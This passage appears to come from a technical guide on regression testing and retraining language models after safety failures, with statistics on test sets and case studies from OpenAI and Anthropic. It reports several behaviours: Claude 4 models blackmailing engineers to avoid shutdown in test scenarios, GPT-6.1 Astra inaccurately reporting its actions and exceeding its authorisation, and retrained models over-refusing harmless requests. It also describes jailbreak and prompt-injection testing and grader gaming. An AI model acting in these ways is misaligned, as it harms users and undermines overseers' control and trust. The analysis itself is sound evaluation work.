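The developer could also run each item ten times and keep only those that fail at least three times. This would keep nearly all the stubborn items and drop nearly all the others. But the dropped items produced more than half of the original failures, so a team that discards them would stop tracking many of the failures users experience. The team could instead keep them as a separate group and generate more replies for each.

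Even after this screening, the baseline has to come from new replies. An item that truly fails 20% of the time has about a one in three chance of failing at least three times out of ten. When it does, it fails 3.5 times on average, so a baseline calculated from the screening replies would average 35% instead of 20%.

Rerunning the old model removes the effect of luck, but the test set is still biased towards that model's particular weaknesses. Suppose two models each always fail on 5% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. On a set made from the first model's failures, the first model scores 0% however often the developer runs it and the second scores about 95%, even though they are equally reliable in ordinary use. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in a test of *jailbreaks*, prompts written to make a model break its safety rules. GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than Astra,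 which OpenAI says is expected because attackers designed the prompts to defeat earlier models.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports results on "User Flagged Failures", a set of conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The same caution applies here because the errors came from earlier models, which gave the new model an advantage. OpenAI also found improvements on a set it describes as representative of conversations with many factual claims, and this bias is less likely to affect that result.

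### The sets for distress and emotional reliance

In October 2025 OpenAI added two sets to its Production Benchmarks. One covers unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and the other covers conversations where the user may be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI built both sets around cases where its existing models fell short, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

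A random sample would have been a very inefficient way to find such conversations. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a developer would need about 10 million random messages to find 1,000 of them. It estimates that 0.03% show signs of heightened emotional attachment, so finding 1,000 of those would take more than 3 million.

OpenAI compared the version of GPT-5 it released on 15 August with the 3 October update. The two new sets did not exist in August, so the company ran the August version on them later. It also reported results from production traffic and from clinicians who rated replies to difficult conversations. The table's figures for the fall in offline failures are calculated from the pass rates.

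| Area | Offline pass rate, 15 August | Offline pass rate, 3 October | Fall in offline failures | Claimed fall in production | Fall found by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% | 90% | 65% | 39% (677 replies) |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% | 95% | about 80% | 42% (507 replies) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% (630 replies) |

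When OpenAI reran the August version on the mental health set, it failed 73% of the time, so most of these failures were repeatable and little of the improvement was due to chance. But in the first two areas, failures fell more in offline tests than in production. One likely reason is that OpenAI had picked conversations that its older models handled especially badly.

False alarms in production, which OpenAI accepts in order to find rare cases, may be another. Suppose a grader flags 150 replies, 50 of them wrongly. If a repair cuts the real failures from 100 to 20 and the false alarms stay at 50, the flags fall to 70, a drop of 53% when the real drop is 80%. OpenAI cautions that small differences in measurement can change its figures substantially and that later figures may not be comparable. It does not say how many bad replies it counted in production, so readers cannot calculate the uncertainty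 in the 65% and 80%.

The clinicians provide a more independent check, but they compared the October update with GPT-4o rather than with the August version, so their figures cannot directly confirm the offline improvement. Whether their 71% to 77% agreement with one another is good depends on how often they judged replies undesirable. Two clinicians would agree by chance 50% of the time if each objected to half the replies, and 68% of the time if each objected to only a fifth.

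This disagreement also affects what a score of 97.6% means. The automatic grader applies OpenAI's own guides, and a clinician who reads the guides differently might object to many replies that pass. OpenAI used the same guides to teach the model and to track its performance, so the score partly measures how well the model learned OpenAI's definition. It is also unclear how strict the test is. The system card says a reply passes if it contains nothing OpenAI's policies disallow, while the blog post describes what appear to be the same scores as compliance with "desired behaviors", which sounds more demanding.

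All the evidence points in the same direction, and the update very probably made ChatGPT better at these conversations, though the size of the improvement is less certain. OpenAI also decided to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models, so the test sets used to measure the improvement can also be used to check whether later models lose it.

### One incident, many tests

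The inhaler conversation tests only one request, and a model could learn to handle it while still promising to remind people about parking meters. So the developer writes variants that change one thing at a time. The user might ask politely or impatiently, in English or in Spanish, about a medicine or a film. If the model fails mainly on medicines, that pattern also helps the developer diagnose the problem.

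Longer conversations need separate tests. With its October update, OpenAI tested long conversations based on real situations, chosen because the model was likely to fail in them, and estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable. But in a fixed conversation, the user's messages stay the same whatever the new model writes. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI added tests in which another model plays a difficult user and continues the conversation, and a grader checks every reply.

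Scoring each reply separately can make a long conversation look safer than it is. On the emotional reliance version of this test, 96.3% of GPT-5.5 Instant's replies complied with policy, down from 99.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant. If failures were independent, 53% of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one bad reply for the newer model, compared with 10% for the older one. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so the real percentages should be lower, but the gap between the models is still larger than the per-reply scores suggest. Simulated users also make the comparison noisier, because each model ends up in different conversations.

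Some failures involve several conversations. A user might mention violent thoughts in one and ask an apparently harmless question in another a day later. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short safety notes that carry such warning signs from one conversation to the next. In tests that imitated high-risk situations, the notes improved GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. These gains are hard to judge without the starting scores, since a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. In ordinary chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes.

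A developer can automate part of this work by using the incident as a red-team seed. Anthropic's Petri, an open-source tool released in October 2025, starts from a short written scenario. One model probes the model under test over many turns, playing the user and simulating any tools, and another model scores the result. Bloom, which Anthropic released two months later, generates many scenarios from a description of a behaviour, and example conversations if there are any, to measure how often the behaviour occurs. The seed for the reminder failure could describe a worried parent who relies on the assistant to remember a medicine.

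OpenAI used GPT-Red and other attacker models to generate the fixed set of jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had produced none of the training data, which helps show whether the model learned to resist more than familiar attacks. In a separate test, attackers can adapt over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. This standard becomes very strict as the number of attempts grows. A model with a 99% chance of resisting each independent attempt has only a 37% chance of resisting 100 of them.

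Generated variants can become unlike anything a user would write. An attacker model rewarded for causing false promises may produce bizarre prompts that work, but the developer would learn little from them about reminders. Developers should therefore keep the original conversation in the set and score it separately from its variants.

OpenAI has also used this approach for agents. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model for long-running tasks failed in internal use in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, then built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and gave users more control before restoring limited access. It says that improving the model on the new tests led to safer behaviour in production, but the other changes make it difficult to say how much each measure contributed.

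### How many items the set needs

The number of items depends on how small a change the developer wants to detect. For two models with pass rates p₁ and p₂, each tested on n independent items, a common approximation is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a fall from 95% to 90%, the formula gives

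7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430 items per model

| Fall in pass rate | Items needed per model |
|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | about 140 |
| 95% to 90% | about 430 |
| 95% to 92% | about 1,050 |
| 99% to 98% | about 2,300 |

With only 100 items, the chance of detecting the fall from 95% to 90% is about 27%.

The items have to be independent, and variants of one incident are not. If m incidents have k variants each, and the results for variants of the same incident have a correlation of ρ, the set is worth about

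mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent items. Forty-three incidents with ten variants each make 430 items, but with a correlation of 0.3 they are worth only 116. Even with an unlimited number of variants they would never be worth more than 43 / 0.3, or about 143. The same formula applies to repeated replies to one prompt. Repetition gives a better estimate of how often the model fails that prompt, but a general claim about reminders needs more incidents.

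A developer can learn more from a small test set by giving the old and new models the same items and looking only at those on which they disagree. The *exact McNemar test*, which OpenAI used for GPT-5.5 Instant, works this way. If the new model fails 13 items that the old one passed and passes 3 that the old one failed, its score on a set of 200 falls by 5 percentage points. If there were no real difference between the models, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would occur about 2% of the time. A split of 33 to 23 would also lower the score by 5 points, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 23% of the time.

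The results for GPT-5.5 Instant show how much the set matters. The table gives the pass rates of four Instant models, listed by version number, for five of the eight categories. The last column refers to the change from 5.3 to 5.5:

| Type of content | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.5 | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 84.4% | 76.6% | 86.7% | 70.3% | Yes |
| Sexual content | 93.2% | 94.0% | 85.7% | 80.6% | Yes |
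| Hate | 92.3% | 85.2% | 90.4% | 82.7% | No |
| Sexual content involving minors | 92.4% | 90.8% | 84.5% | 81.0% | No |
| Extremism | 100% | 98.1% | 100% | 94.3% | No |

The 7.7-point fall for hate was not significant, but the smaller 5.1-point fall for sexual content was, possibly because the hate set is smaller. The extremism scores are consistent with a set of only 53 conversations, in which GPT-5.3 Instant failed none and GPT-5.5 Instant failed three. If so, chance would produce a change at least this large about a quarter of the time. The lack of significance would then mean that the test was too small to tell whether safety had changed, and would not be evidence that the model is as safe as before.

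Comparing each model only with the one before it can also hide a gradual decline. The pass rate for sexual content involving minors fell by 1.6, 6.3 and 3.5 points over three successive versions. OpenAI's test covers only the last of these drops, but together they put GPT-5.5 Instant 11.4 points below GPT-5.1 Instant. A developer could detect such a decline by also comparing every new model with a fixed earlier version.

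### Setting a threshold

A regression evaluation also needs a threshold score below which the developer will act. If the old model's true pass rate is 95%, a threshold of 95% is too high, because the unchanged model would miss it about half the time. With 430 independent items, chance moves the score by about one percentage point in a typical run. A threshold of 93.3% would wrongly fail the unchanged model about 5% of the time, while a model with a true pass rate of 90% would pass only about 1% of the time. This calculation assumes that the developer knows the old model's rate from many earlier runs. If it has run the old model only once, the old model's score is uncertain as well as the new one's.

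A model that answers correctly 98% of the time has only an 82% chance of passing all ten repetitions of one item. Requiring every reply to pass, as programmers do with ordinary regression tests, would therefore be too strict for a false reminder. The rule makes more sense for an agent that deletes a user's files, where a single failure may justify holding back the release until somebody understands it.

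The developer should also set the number of attempts in advance. If a model that ought to fail has a 20% chance of passing on each try, a team that tries three times will get at least one pass 49% of the time. Running many tests also makes false alarms more likely. With eight independent tests and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, an unchanged model has a 34% chance of failing at least one.

### Tests that block a release

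A failed test can block a release, or the developer can simply track the result. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant despite the significant declines for gore and sexual content. The company tests the model without the safeguards used in ChatGPT, and it pointed to an additional filter meant to keep graphic sexual content from users and to stricter protections for users it believes are under 18. In August 2025, it had also released its fast GPT-5 model even though the model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate and sexually exploitative content. Researchers read the failures involving sexually exploitative content and judged them low in severity, and the company promised improvements in both categories.

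These decisions may be reasonable, since a filter can make up for a weakness in the model, but the developer then also needs to test the filter. The filter for sexual content doesn't address gore, and the additional protections cover only users whom OpenAI believes to be minors, so the model's decline on gore apparently remained for adults.

The developer's evidence may also conflict. GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower on emotional reliance, but the difference was not statistically significant, and OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model on real users. It released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The online result is only weak reassurance, because a small trial could easily miss a change in how often such rare replies occur.

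The clearest recent example of a blocked release is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model did worse than its predecessor in two unnamed safety evaluations. The model did not always report its actions accurately, and it sometimes went beyond its task without asking permission. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting on its work.

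Blocking the release held back an improvement. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the new model was less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. Persistence makes an agent more useful, but it may also make the agent continue when it should stop and ask. OpenAI's agents had exceeded their limits in real incidents that summer, so the two evaluations may have drawn on past failures. The press reports do not give the evaluations' source.

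By then OpenAI also had blocking tests at an earlier stage. For GPT-6 Astra, it introduced alignment evaluations that a model must pass before employees can use it. Testing this early matters for agents that can act on their own, because internal use already exposes the company's systems to them.

A test is suitable for blocking a release if the failure is serious, people agree on its definition, and false alarms are rare. A test for the false reminder would probably qualify in a medical product, but in a general chatbot it would probably only be worth tracking. Tracking tests can be noisier and more experimental, but someone still has to review the results. In April 2025, testers had doubts about GPT-4o, but OpenAI had no agreed rule for what to do about them.

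### When a set wears out

An evaluation set *saturates* when new models get nearly everything right. OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks because its older Standard set had saturated and no longer showed incremental changes. It added the simulated conversations about mental health partly for the same reason, but they soon saturated too. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Instant both score 100% on these conversations, and GPT-5.5 Instant scores 99.9%.

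Models that all score perfectly on a test can still fail at different rates in live use. Williams and colleagues report that four successive GPT-5 models had no failures on the extremism prompts, while the failure rate in production went from 0.1 to 2.0, 0.8 and then 4.6 per 100,000 replies. A test that every model passes cannot rank them, though this doesn't settle how well the Challenging Prompts predict live behaviour in general. If the extremism set has 53 items, a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5% on prompts like these.

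A developer can reasonably stop using a saturated set to measure progress, but the set may still be worth running because the old failure can return. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks it had found in earlier testing periods, alongside new attacks. A developer with limited time could run a sample of the old items on each candidate and the whole set before a major release.

OpenAI has dropped other tests. It replaced its StrongReject jailbreak test, which inserted known tricks into fixed prompts, with attackers that adapt over several turns. It also retired two tests of *prompt injection*, in which hidden instructions in an email or web page are meant to take control of the model. On one of them, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 56%, and every later Instant model scored about 99%. Part of that rise may come from training on similar examples, because the GPT-5.4 card says its versions of these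 tests came from the same data as the training examples. When developers retrain a model, they need to keep test incidents out of the training data.

When a developer replaces a test set, new scores are no longer directly comparable with old ones. OpenAI warns that figures from different system cards are generally not comparable because its policies, graders and data change, so it reports scores for earlier models alongside those for each new model. A developer that wants a longer record can run at least one old model on both the old and new sets. If that model scores lower on the new set, the difference shows how much harder the new questions are.

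Some items become outdated because the right answer changes. If the company gives its assistant a working reminder tool, "I can't set reminders" becomes a failure. The inhaler conversation can stay in the set, but the developer has to add the tool to the test and rewrite the definition of failure, or the new model will lose points for doing what the user asked.

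## Retraining on failures without damaging other behaviour

Once a test shows how often the old model fails, the developer can try to train the failure out. Depending on the cause, they can train the model on better answers, change what its training rewards, or remove the data that caused the failure. Any of these changes can fix the reported cases and still make the model worse overall.

### Matching the method to the cause

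The simplest repair is to write a correct reply to each failed conversation prefix and add these examples to the supervised fine-tuning data. This suits failures caused by a gap in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gap at Anthropic. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. The researchers concluded that the models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while the tests had the models act through software tools. When they added tool definitions to the existing safety exercises, the misbehaviour became much rarer, even though the exercises did not need the tools.

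The content of the corrected answers matters too. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. After Kutasov and colleagues trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted similar temptations, it still misbehaved in 15%. When the training replies also discussed the ethical reasons for acting well, the rate fell to about 3%. A corrected reply to the reminder request should therefore probably explain that the assistant cannot send messages later, rather than just leave out the promise.

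Imitation makes the good reply more likely but does not single out the bad one. *Preference pairs* do both. Each pair has a better and a worse reply to the same prefix, and a common method, direct preference optimization, minimises

L = −log σ(β · [log(π(good)/π₀(good)) − log(π(bad)/π₀(bad))])

Here π is the probability that the new model gives a reply, π₀ is the old model's probability, σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the gap counts. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the good reply and halving that of the bad one lowers the loss to 0.63.

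When a model is trained on preference pairs, the loss depends only on the gap between how likely the good and bad replies are. It can therefore fall even if both become less likely, for example if the good reply becomes half as likely and the bad one an eighth as likely. The lost probability then goes to other replies that nobody has rated. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reproduces a human researcher's proposal that avoids preference pairs for this reason. The proposal cites an earlier experiment in which such training moved a small Llama model in the wrong direction, cutting its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

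Preference pairs suit a model that can give the right answer but often picks the wrong one. If it goes wrong only in certain contexts, such as when a user insists on a false claim, the developer can also use the model as its own teacher. The developer asks the question without the pressure, records the probabilities the model assigns to each word, and trains it to assign the same probabilities under pressure. Chen and colleagues found that, for sycophancy in one small model, imitation alone closed at most 6.0% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. Imitation combined with this self-teaching closed 18.7%, and a search with no restriction on the method reached 26.4%. They ran each search only once, so the exact differences are uncertain.

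A grader's score can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning when many replies would be acceptable, or when the fault develops over a long conversation. OpenAI used this approach to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5. Because the grader scores replies that the model writes during training, it can also penalise new versions of the fault. But if the grader rewards bad replies by mistake, the model learns to write more like them.

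If training taught the failure, corrective examples have to counteract whatever taught it, so removing the source is better. OpenAI did this when it dropped the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out training examples with creature words. Removing only the reward would have left those examples in place.

Anthropic could not identify a single root cause for cybersecurity incidents involving its models. It found that the biased reasoning involved had become less common in successive models, and tentatively attributed the decline to broad changes in its reinforcement learning and alignment training. A developer can still improve a model without knowing the cause of a failure, but will find it harder to tell which change helped.

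### A limit on newly broken examples

A developer who only maximises the score on past failures has no reason to protect anything else. One solution is to treat the repair as a constrained problem:

maximise f(π) subject to r(π) ≤ ε

In this formula, π is a complete training plan, including data, settings and method. f(π) is the score on the failures, and r(π) is the number of examples in the retention set that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The developer accepts at most ε of these. Suppose one version fixes 95 of 100 failures and breaks eight old examples, while another fixes 85 and breaks one. With ε = 2, the developer must choose the second version, although the first gets more answers right in total.

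Atreja, White and colleagues (2026) use this rule with ε = 2 in *Pioneer Agent*. They chose a fixed number because a percentage would allow more damage on a larger retention set, and they argue that even one systematic regression deserves investigation. But a fixed number makes the rule stricter on larger sets. In one of their cases, the retention set had 198 examples. A repair that breaks 1% of what the old model could do would pass 68% of the time, and one that breaks 3% would pass 6% of the time. With 2,000 examples, both would almost always fail.

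The rule also needs adjusting for chat models, because their replies vary. Suppose a model answers each of 200 retention examples correctly 98% of the time. If the developer retests the unchanged model, about four examples will appear broken, and the model will meet the limit of two only 24% of the time. The developer can instead collect several replies to each example and count how many more failures the retrained model has than a fresh run of the old one.

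### How Pioneer Agent builds a repair

Pioneer Agent automates the whole process for small models that do one job, such as sorting customer requests. Its developers work at Fastino Labs, which also makes one of the models in their experiments, so a vendor is testing its own product. Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs the process in these steps:

1. It reads logs in which a judge has marked each reply as a pass or a failure, and groups the failures by apparent cause.
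2. It sets aside failures that retraining cannot fix, such as ambiguous requests and errors in the prompt.
3. It writes new inputs for each remaining group, to check that the deployed model really does fail on them.
4. It assembles training data, usually 40–60% correct examples (mainly corrected failures), 25–35% *hard negatives* and 10–20% replayed data.
5. It trains two or three versions and tests them on the failures and on the retention set.
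6. It proposes a version for release if the score on the failures reaches a target, 96% by default, and the version breaks no more than two retention examples. Otherwise it tries again or goes back to the best earlier version.

A hard negative is an input that closely resembles a failure but has a different right answer. If a model mistakes requests to change the app's language for translation requests, the training data needs examples of both. Without the translation requests, the model could learn to answer "change language" every time. For the false reminder, the hard negatives would be conversations in which the assistant has a working reminder tool and should use it.

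The replayed data comes from the previous round of training and helps preserve what the model already learned. Replay matters more in Pioneer Agent because each round starts from the original base model. This lets the agent undo a bad round by going back to the earlier dataset, but the new model is trained on only a small part of the previous round's data.

Each new version must also pass the previous round's test with at most two regressions. This limit applies to each round separately, so the model could lose two different examples in each of ten rounds and end up failing 20 that it originally passed. Atreja and colleagues' conclusion that performance can never decline from one round to the next is therefore too strong. Comparing each version with the original model on a fixed retention set would reveal the loss.

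### Results on AdaptFT-Bench

To test the agent, Atreja and colleagues built AdaptFT-Bench from public question sets. It has seven scenarios, each with three batches of about 500 artificial log entries. The researchers distorted many of the inputs. Some distortions, such as typos, don't change the right answer. Others poison the example, for instance by changing "bought" to "didn't buy" in a mathematics problem but keeping the old answer. The share of poisoned entries rises from 15% to 25% and then 40%.

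Pioneer Agent is compared with *naive retraining*, which trains on everything once per batch. About 30% of the noisy failures have no correction, so the model learns from its own wrong answers, and about half of the poisoned examples have an incorrect correction. Pioneer Agent filters the data, can retrain twice per batch, and keeps the old version if the new one is worse. The table shows the scores before the noisy batches and at the end. The scores for news and dialogue measure how many word pairs a summary shares with a reference summary, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

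| Task and model | Agent, start | Agent, end | Naive, start | Naive, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.9 | 81.2 | 71.6 | 64.7 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.2-3B | 27.8 | 34.8 | 19.8 | 14.5 |
| Science, Llama 3.2-3B | 74.2 | 78.4 | 52.9 | 55.8 |
| Trivia, Llama 3.2-3B | 73.5 | 76.1 | 34.0 | 33.1 |
| Programming, Qwen3-8B | 89.0 | 90.3 | 74.4 | 72.5 |
| News summaries, Qwen3-8B | 38.9 | 43.1 | 10.9 | 6.5 |
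| Dialogue summaries, Qwen3-8B | 35.6 | 41.4 | 21.7 | 16.8 |

In their abstract, Atreja and colleagues write that naive retraining "degrades by up to 43 points". The 43 points are the final gap between the two methods on trivia, 76.1% against 33.1%. The naively retrained model lost only 0.9 points on trivia, and 39.5 points of the gap existed before any noisy data arrived. The largest drop in accuracy from start to finish was 6.9 points, for Qwen on mathematics, and the naive model improved on science. Naive retraining did harm in six of the seven scenarios, but much less than the 43 points given in the abstract.

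A more controlled experiment gave every training example a correct answer, even the poisoned ones. On 572 mathematics problems, the untrained model scored 56.6%, naive retraining 64.4%, training only on clean data 71.2%, and Pioneer Agent 72.2%. The agent's lead over training on clean data is about six problems and could easily be chance. On the distorted problems, the agent's model scored 61.7%, slightly below the 62.6% of the model trained on clean data, which does not support Atreja and colleagues' suggestion that exposure to harmless noise made the agent's model more robust. The clearest result is that leaving out poisoned examples improved accuracy over naive retraining.

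The team also tested the agent on two tasks without artificial noise, although the inputs came from public benchmarks. In the first, a model sorted 2,999 requests into 30 categories and got 453 wrong. After one round of training, it got 450 of those right and broke only one of 198 examples in the retention set. The agent then added 17 examples aimed at the remaining errors, but accuracy on the 453 requests fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, so the agent went back to the earlier version.

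In the second task, the model had to find names in text and reported far too many. The agent retrained it, switched to a larger model, and raised the confidence threshold for reporting a name from the usual 0.5 to 0.99, a change that required no training. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed names and false alarms, rose from 0.345 to 0.810.

### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

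Chen and colleagues, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the more open-ended task of inventing training methods to counter ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and the concealment of uncertainty. For each failure, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing methods and sharing their results. For each method, they had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to train a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Claude was not allowed to train the models on its own answers or those of any larger model.

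The score was the share of the gap to 100% that a method closed, so improving a model from 60% to 80% on a benchmark closes half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks per failure with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 34%, although the ordinary average is 62%.

According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, they also beat the untrained model on a benchmark Claude had never seen, and they generally still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

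To check for side effects, Chen and colleagues tested every trained model on 300 general knowledge questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 requests with exact instructions, such as a word limit. They rejected a method if the 95% confidence interval of any score fell entirely below the untrained model's. With so few questions, a method could pass even if a score dropped by about 11 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. None of these drops failed the check, but a drop in all ten models is very unlikely to be due to chance.

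The researchers write that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that the model is unharmed. They would need about 16 times as many questions to detect a drop a quarter as large. Comparing the two models question by question would give them some of that precision with fewer questions.

For comparison, 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. Claude's best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. On three of them, no human proposal that passed the side-effect check scored above zero.

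Anthropic says this is not a direct comparison, because the people could not see how their methods performed and improve them. Claude's result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts per failure, and some of those will have scored well by luck. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. The most striking figures, 85% of the gap closed on deception against 20% for people, compare Claude's winning methods with the average of six human proposals. According to the same summary, Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

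The two best proposals on deception were similar. Both trained the model to stand by the answers it gave when not under pressure, and both included examples in which the user was right, so that the model would not learn to contradict everyone. Chen and colleagues think the result supports a division of work in which people choose what to measure, Claude searches for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

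### When the model memorises the reported cases

Pioneer Agent's score of 99.3% on the misclassified requests is weaker evidence than it looks, because the training data included the corrected failures and the agent then tested the model on them. A model that had memorised the 453 answers would score 100%. The single regression among 198 retention examples is better evidence that the retraining did not damage other behaviour, although it is compatible with damage to about 2.4% of such requests. Neither number shows how the model would handle new requests similar to the ones it misclassified.

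Test cases can differ from the training data and still be too similar to it to show whether a fix generalises. Chen and colleagues had Claude optimise a model against one prompt injection benchmark. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. When the score covered several benchmarks with different kinds of attack, the best method also improved performance on a benchmark that wasn't included in the score.

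Kutasov and colleagues similarly found that training on dilemmas like those in the blackmail tests greatly reduced failures on those tests but did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated audit. They consider this risky because the developer loses a useful warning sign while most of the problem remains. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, whereas Opus 4 failed it up to 96% of the time. But Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Opus 4.5.

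Training data that looked quite different from the test worked better. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced the failure as much as 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test, and the resulting model did better on the broader audit. Direct training is still sensible for a narrow fault, such as one specific jailbreak. The false reminder is probably narrow too, unless the model also makes false claims about having done other things.

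The basic safeguard is to separate training and test data by incident. Suppose a developer has 50 incidents with ten variants each and randomly puts 80% of the examples into training. Nearly every test example will have another variant of the same incident in the training data, and the inhaler conversation may appear in both with only the medicine changed. If the developer instead assigns 40 whole incidents to training and keeps ten for the test, the test measures whether the model can apply what it learned to new incidents.

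*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) applies this idea to an automated repair tool. The tool starts with one example of a failure and generates categories of requests that might cause it. It uses some of the examples in the training categories for tuning and reserves clearly different categories for the final test. On sycophancy, the repaired model failed 5.3% of the time in the reserved categories, close to the 5% target.

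A separate test split is not independent if the same tool generates all the data. On an established sycophancy benchmark, the failure rate fell from 68% to 42%, a real improvement but much less impressive than the result on A3's own test. The two tests measure different things, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but a developer who had looked only at A3's test might have thought the problem was almost solved.

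### Excessive refusal and other overcorrections

A model can stop doing something harmful by refusing anything that resembles it. Such a model can still score well on a benchmark that contains only harmful requests. When Chen and colleagues optimised for one such benchmark, HarmBench, the methods they rejected for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those they accepted. In the most extreme cases, the trained model answered only 6% of harmless requests, below the required minimum of 58%.

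The problem was just as clear in larger models. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the researchers rejected 73 versions for side effects, 69 of which had become too reluctant to help. The highest-scoring rejected version had an overall safety score of 48.0, compared with 21.6 for the best acceptable one. Without a check on harmless requests, the researchers would have chosen the rejected version.

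The standard remedy is to pair each difficult request with a similar-looking harmless one, in both training and testing. A3 generates 20 harmful and 20 harmless requests for each category. In the harmless requests for sycophancy, the user correctly points out a mistake and the model should agree. Zhang and colleagues set three goals: a failure rate below 5%, a loss of at most one percentage point on general benchmarks, and as few overreactions to harmless requests as possible. In the held-out sycophancy categories, the repaired model overreacted 1.1% of the time.

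A limit on refusals needs some margin. In the 32-billion-parameter run, the winning version barely met the limit, and in another run on a 72-billion-parameter model, the winner cleared it by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. Such narrow passes are expected when a search tries hundreds of versions, because the highest scores lie close to the limit and some versions pass by luck. The developer should test the chosen version again on new harmless requests before release.

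### Forgetting

Retraining can also damage abilities unrelated to the failure. Zhang and colleagues found settings that repaired sycophancy well in Qwen 2.5, then used them on Llama 3.1, a model of similar size. Llama's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general knowledge test, fell from 46% to 12%, which is close to what guessing would score. Settings that are safe for one model may therefore damage another, so the developer has to rerun the retention tests after changing the base model.

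To prevent this, A3 filled 85% of Llama's training data with ordinary examples, leaving only 15% for the repair. The model kept its abilities, but its sycophancy fell by little more than two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding the corrective examples to the general training data when the developer next builds the model, instead of training a finished model on them. This should protect other behaviour better, but users have to wait longer for the repair.

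Developers can also limit how much retraining changes the model. Low-rank adaptation, which A3 uses, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Another method adds a penalty that grows as the new model's word probabilities move away from the old model's. In the automated researchers study, 63% of the proposed methods either used such a penalty or replayed ordinary data. These precautions reduce forgetting but do not always prevent it, as the drops in instruction-following show.

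The better a model already is at a task, the further retraining can lower its accuracy. When Pioneer Agent trained Qwen3-8B on science questions, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 87.8% before later attempts raised it to 93.3%. The agent could undo the early damage because it was testing the same ability it was training. It would not have detected a loss in an ability it wasn't testing.

In their larger runs, which trained against ten failures at once, Chen and colleagues found little sign that repairing one safety problem worsened another. Of the 340 versions of the 32-billion-parameter model, 135 became somewhat more likely to give harmful help, but only two got worse by a statistically significant amount on any of the ten failures.

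### When the grader is also the reward

Suppose a model makes false promises in 20% of its replies to reminder requests. The grader catches the usual wording, found in 18% of replies, but misses vague promises such as "I'll keep Thursday in mind", found in the other 2%. After the developer trains the model with the grader's score as the reward, the usual wording appears in only 1% of replies, but vague promises have risen to 12%. Measured by the same grader, the failure rate would fall from 18% to 1%, while the true rate fell only from 20% to 13%.

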